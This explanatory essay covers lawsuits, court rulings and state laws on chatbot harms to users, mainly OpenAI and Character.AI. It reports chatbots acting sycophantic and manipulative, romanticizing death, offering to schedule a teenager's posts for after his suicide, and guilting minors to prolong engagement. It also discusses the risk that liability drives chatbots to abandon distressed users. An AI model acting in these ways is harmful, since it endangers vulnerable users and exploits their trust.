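Families mostly sue under old legal doctrines. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) lists strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. Under strict liability, a maker pays for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful. A product can be defective because a safer design was feasible or because the maker failed to warn users of a danger. Negligence requires proof that the company didn't take reasonable care.

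Plaintiffs attribute the defect to OpenAI's pursuit of engagement. In seven suits filed in November 2025, they allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative (Fortune, 2025). The families in the coordinated cases argue that OpenAI chose emotional intimacy over safety when it designed ChatGPT.

According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the Raines say OpenAI could stop dangerous conversations or flag them for human review, and already blocked users who asked for copyrighted material, but chose not to intervene over self-harm. If that is right, OpenAI protected publishers, who can easily sue, better than it protected a teenager. Meta's chatbot rules also protected a pop star better than they protected a child.

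The newest of these cases may be the most important test of OpenAI's safeguards, because the death came after the company had introduced parental controls and age prediction and retired GPT-4o. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT romanticized death, raised dark philosophical ideas unprompted and agreed to help schedule posts that would appear after he died. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that his father believes the conversations persuaded Mathias that someone of his character was bound to suffer. The family had never worried about ChatGPT, according to Focal News, and parental controls do little when parents see no reason to turn them on.

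The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling consumers ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't. Misleading consumers is generally easier to prove than causing a suicide, because the state doesn't have to show why a particular person died. According to Tech Policy Press, the states cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI worked to increase engagement and make users dependent. They also cite the computing power that OpenAI promised its safety researchers and reportedly never delivered.

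California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is more concerned with release speed than with long conversations. He claims that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety" and failed to keep its models secure (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). His suit accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and calls it a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers a whole community (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

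OpenAI responded to the eight states' lawsuit by pointing to its protections for teenagers, which it called "industry-leading", and said it wanted policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company" (Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). Meta and Character.AI have made the same request, which is reasonable under the race model.

### What courts have decided

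The most important ruling so far came in Garcia's case against Character.AI in May 2025. As Moen recounts, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She held that the app was a product for claims about its defects, such as missing age checks and reporting tools, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment barred the whole suit. Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. FIRE, a free speech group, calls her analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. A serious argument for the defense is that if chatbot output has no protection, a government could dictate what chatbots may write about gender or marriage, as a critic of the suits pointed out in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits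 Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

Conway's distinction between a defect and an idea partly resolves this. A court can ask why an app let a 14-year-old in without deciding which opinions the app may express. The distinction is much harder to apply to sycophancy, because flattery is a design choice made entirely of words.

Garcia permanently dropped her suit on October 15, 2026, as part of the settlement, so no appeals court will review the judge's reasoning. The settlement terms are not on the docket. In April 2026, another federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit against OpenAI over a murder and a suicide. He refused because parallel state proceedings wouldn't resolve all the claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), and he did not decide which side is right.

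OpenAI's main technical defense in the coordinated cases is that ChatGPT is a service. If the judge agrees, strict product liability won't apply and the families will have to prove carelessness. OpenAI also points to users' conduct, arguing for example that Adam Raine broke its terms of use. It filed his transcripts under seal, but reported in December 2025 that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. The public may therefore see more of the record than either side first quoted.

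### Why liability may discourage reading

In a case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the attacker's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). OpenAI can't make the same argument about Tumbler Ridge, because its employees had read the shooter's conversations. Human review therefore adds legal risk as well as wages, since each conversation a reviewer reads and dismisses could become evidence that the company knew.

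A company's lawyers have some reason to prefer automatic crisis messages to a larger review team. Courts could remove that reason by treating a failure to look for warning signs as negligence too, which is roughly what the Raines ask for.

If OpenAI settled all 33 coordinated suits for $10 million each (an invented price), it would pay $330 million. That is about 1% of its expected 2026 revenue and less than a fifth of the estimated $1.78 billion a year it would cost to read everything its software might flag. The private suits alone would not make reviewing all of that material profitable.

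Lawsuits by state attorneys general are a greater financial threat to OpenAI than lawsuits by families. In New Mexico, a jury and a judge together ordered Meta to pay $942 million. If each of the ten US states suing OpenAI won as much, the total would be $9.4 billion, or 27% of a year's revenue. This isn't a forecast, since the claims differ and Meta disputes the verdict.

Liability is a weak deterrent for a company with little money to lose. A referee approved Character.AI's individual settlements with plaintiffs on October 11, 2026, and the company filed for bankruptcy the next day. A small companion app company that expects one successful lawsuit to put it out of business gains little from preventing a second or third.

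### What the chatbot laws require

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines by their ability to meet a user's social needs. The definition may be broad enough to include ChatGPT. An operator must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and must publish the procedure. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also take measures against sexually explicit images and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. People injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual damages and $1,000 per violation.

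New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires companies to have a procedure for suicidal users. At the start of a conversation and every three hours after that, companies must remind users, including adults, that the companion isn't human. The state can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, or about $5.5 million for a full year, which is about 0.02% of OpenAI's expected revenue.

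Many users will never see the reminders, which appear after three hours of use. Character.AI's active users averaged about two hours a day, by the company's count. If New York's law had applied to Allan Brooks, who spent about 14 hours a day with ChatGPT during his delusion, he would have seen about four reminders a day. They might have helped, but he already knew he was talking to a machine and thought it had confirmed his discovery.

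Washington State went further in 2026 with a law due to take effect in January 2027. It targets techniques that prolong an emotional relationship with minors, including expressions of guilt or loneliness when a user tries to leave. De Freitas and colleagues found very similar behavior in five companion apps. The law would force companies to change how their chatbots are designed, while a reminder requirement only makes them add a message.

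None of these three laws requires a person to read a flagged conversation, so a company can comply by using a classifier and an automatic message. From July 2027, California will require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. This number will be as hard to interpret as OpenAI's count of police referrals, because a company could double it by showing a hotline number to people who don't need one.

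The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into chatbots' effects on children in September 2025, and U.S. senators introduced a bill the next month to ban AI companions for minors (Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*). The FTC's questions to seven companies included how they make money from engagement. The answers could provide the evidence that outsiders lack, but such an inquiry imposes no duties and accuses nobody of breaking the law. More than a year later, Congress had still not required chatbot companies to test their products for harm to children. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) suggests that the growing number of lawsuits could push Congress to act.

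### The case for a duty of care

In *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urges Congress to impose a duty of care that would require companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors, test for it and publish the results. The group argues that voluntary promises don't last, and says that large AI companies have kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. According to leaked documents it cites, Meta trained chatbots to message users first to "improve re-engagement and user retention".

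Unlike a list of required notices, a duty of care covers designs nobody has thought of yet. A company couldn't satisfy the duty with a pop-up if its own tests showed the pop-up didn't work.

The group goes too far in suggesting that such a law would likely have led OpenAI to catch the problems in ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI already tests its safeguards, and its own results were more encouraging than the Youth AI Safety Institute's. A testing requirement may therefore achieve little if the company designs the test, and there is a stronger case for independent testers than for more testing.

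One objection to treating minors differently is privacy, because a company has to work out who is a minor by analyzing users' behavior or asking everyone for identification. A duty that applied only when a company knew a user was a child would avoid this, but would reward companies for not finding out.

A duty of care could also make chatbots too cautious, because companies can be sued over harmful answers but rarely over failing to give helpful ones. Under a strict duty, the safest legal course might be to end every conversation that mentions suicide, including one with a teenager who has told nobody else. In that case, Brandon Estrella, who credits GPT-4o with talking him out of a suicide attempt, would probably have been given a hotline number instead. Legislators could reduce this risk by treating the abandonment of users as a harm in the required tests.

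The third objection is that fixed costs favor large companies. Suppose that testing, age checks and legal advice cost $5 million a year. That would be about 0.01% of OpenAI's expected revenue for 2026, but 8% of Character.AI's annual revenue even if every month matched its best. Exempting small companies would protect competition, but it would also exempt many companion apps, where researchers found some of the most manipulative behavior. It makes more sense to base the requirements on the product's risk, so that a small company would have to do much more for an app offering romantic partners than for a tool that summarizes invoices.

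### Whether scandals cost companies business

ChatGPT kept growing throughout its worst publicity. It had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, two months after the Raine suit, and 1.2 billion in December 2026. It might have grown faster without the lawsuits, but nothing suggests that users left in large numbers.

Advertisers don't seem to have left either. OpenAI's advertising run rate doubled to $2 billion between the end of August 2026 and the holiday season, while eight states alleged that ChatGPT had coached people to hurt themselves. Character.AI's monthly advertising revenue grew fivefold between July 2025 and August 2026, despite Kentucky's lawsuit and the settlements with families.

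OpenAI has lost ground with business customers, but the available accounts attribute this to Anthropic's better tools for programmers and OpenAI's disappointing new model. Some customers may also have worried about safety, but only the companies have information on why customers canceled.

Users have punished caution more visibly than harm. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, complaints brought it back within a day.

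Investors have been more sensitive. They questioned OpenAI's plan for erotica shortly before the company shelved it, and the lawsuits helped scare them away from Character.AI. But scandal was only part of Character.AI's trouble. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company, which had more than $50 million in debt, blamed high development costs for its failure. Neither OpenAI nor Character.AI has publicly traded shares, so no daily share price shows how investors react to each lawsuit.

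### Assessors inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff members would get access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's embedded assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The announcement came about six weeks after three dismissed safety researchers publicly asked OpenAI to give outside assessors the access it had promised. The timing suggests their request may have played a part, but agreements with four organizations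 probably took longer than six weeks to negotiate.

These assessors depend on the company's consent, unlike bank examiners, whose authority comes from the law. A bank therefore can't end the arrangement when it dislikes an examiner's report.

They also specialize in problems other than the harms of everyday chatbot use. METR mostly studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes by acting on their own, Apollo looks for models that deceive their developers, and Goodfire studies how models work internally. Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave, which could in principle be used to find a chatbot's worst replies to distressed users. But even a good study of a model can't show how many flagged conversations people read, or how long a suicidal teenager's parents wait for an alert. The groups that investigate those questions, such as the Youth AI Safety Institute and the Center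 for Countering Digital Hate, have to pose as children because they have no access to the companies' records.

### Design, spending and wording

Lawsuits and press reports have probably changed chatbots' design more than anything else has, mainly for minors. Character.AI stopped offering teenagers its core product, Meta removed their access to its characters, and OpenAI built them a separate version of ChatGPT. Companies had commercial reasons to start with this group, because juries and legislators sympathize with children and many teenagers don't pay.

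The laws in force by December 2026 mostly require procedures and notices, which cost little. They may still have affected design indirectly, since Character.AI acted when a much stricter federal bill was on its way to the Senate. Meta first responded to the Reuters report by changing only wording, and teenagers could still use its characters for another five months. OpenAI's new referral standard also consists of wording, but staff act on it, and the company reported more than 200 referrals in one quarter.

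There is much less evidence that companies spent more on people who read conversations. The clearest new expense, OpenAI's monitoring system, covers how AI models behave during research. OpenAI has not published how many reviewers it had before and after the lawsuits, so it is unclear whether the team grew.

The measures in the table change what users see or when staff call the police, but not who approves a release or how executives earn bonuses. In a list of remedies published by Georgetown Law (2025), three former federal regulators propose separating decisions about model safety from decisions about revenue, tying pay to safety outcomes, and publishing the names of the people who authorized each release. They think companies are unlikely to do this on their own because it may cost them money. An attorney general could demand these changes in a settlement, when a company has more reason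 to agree.
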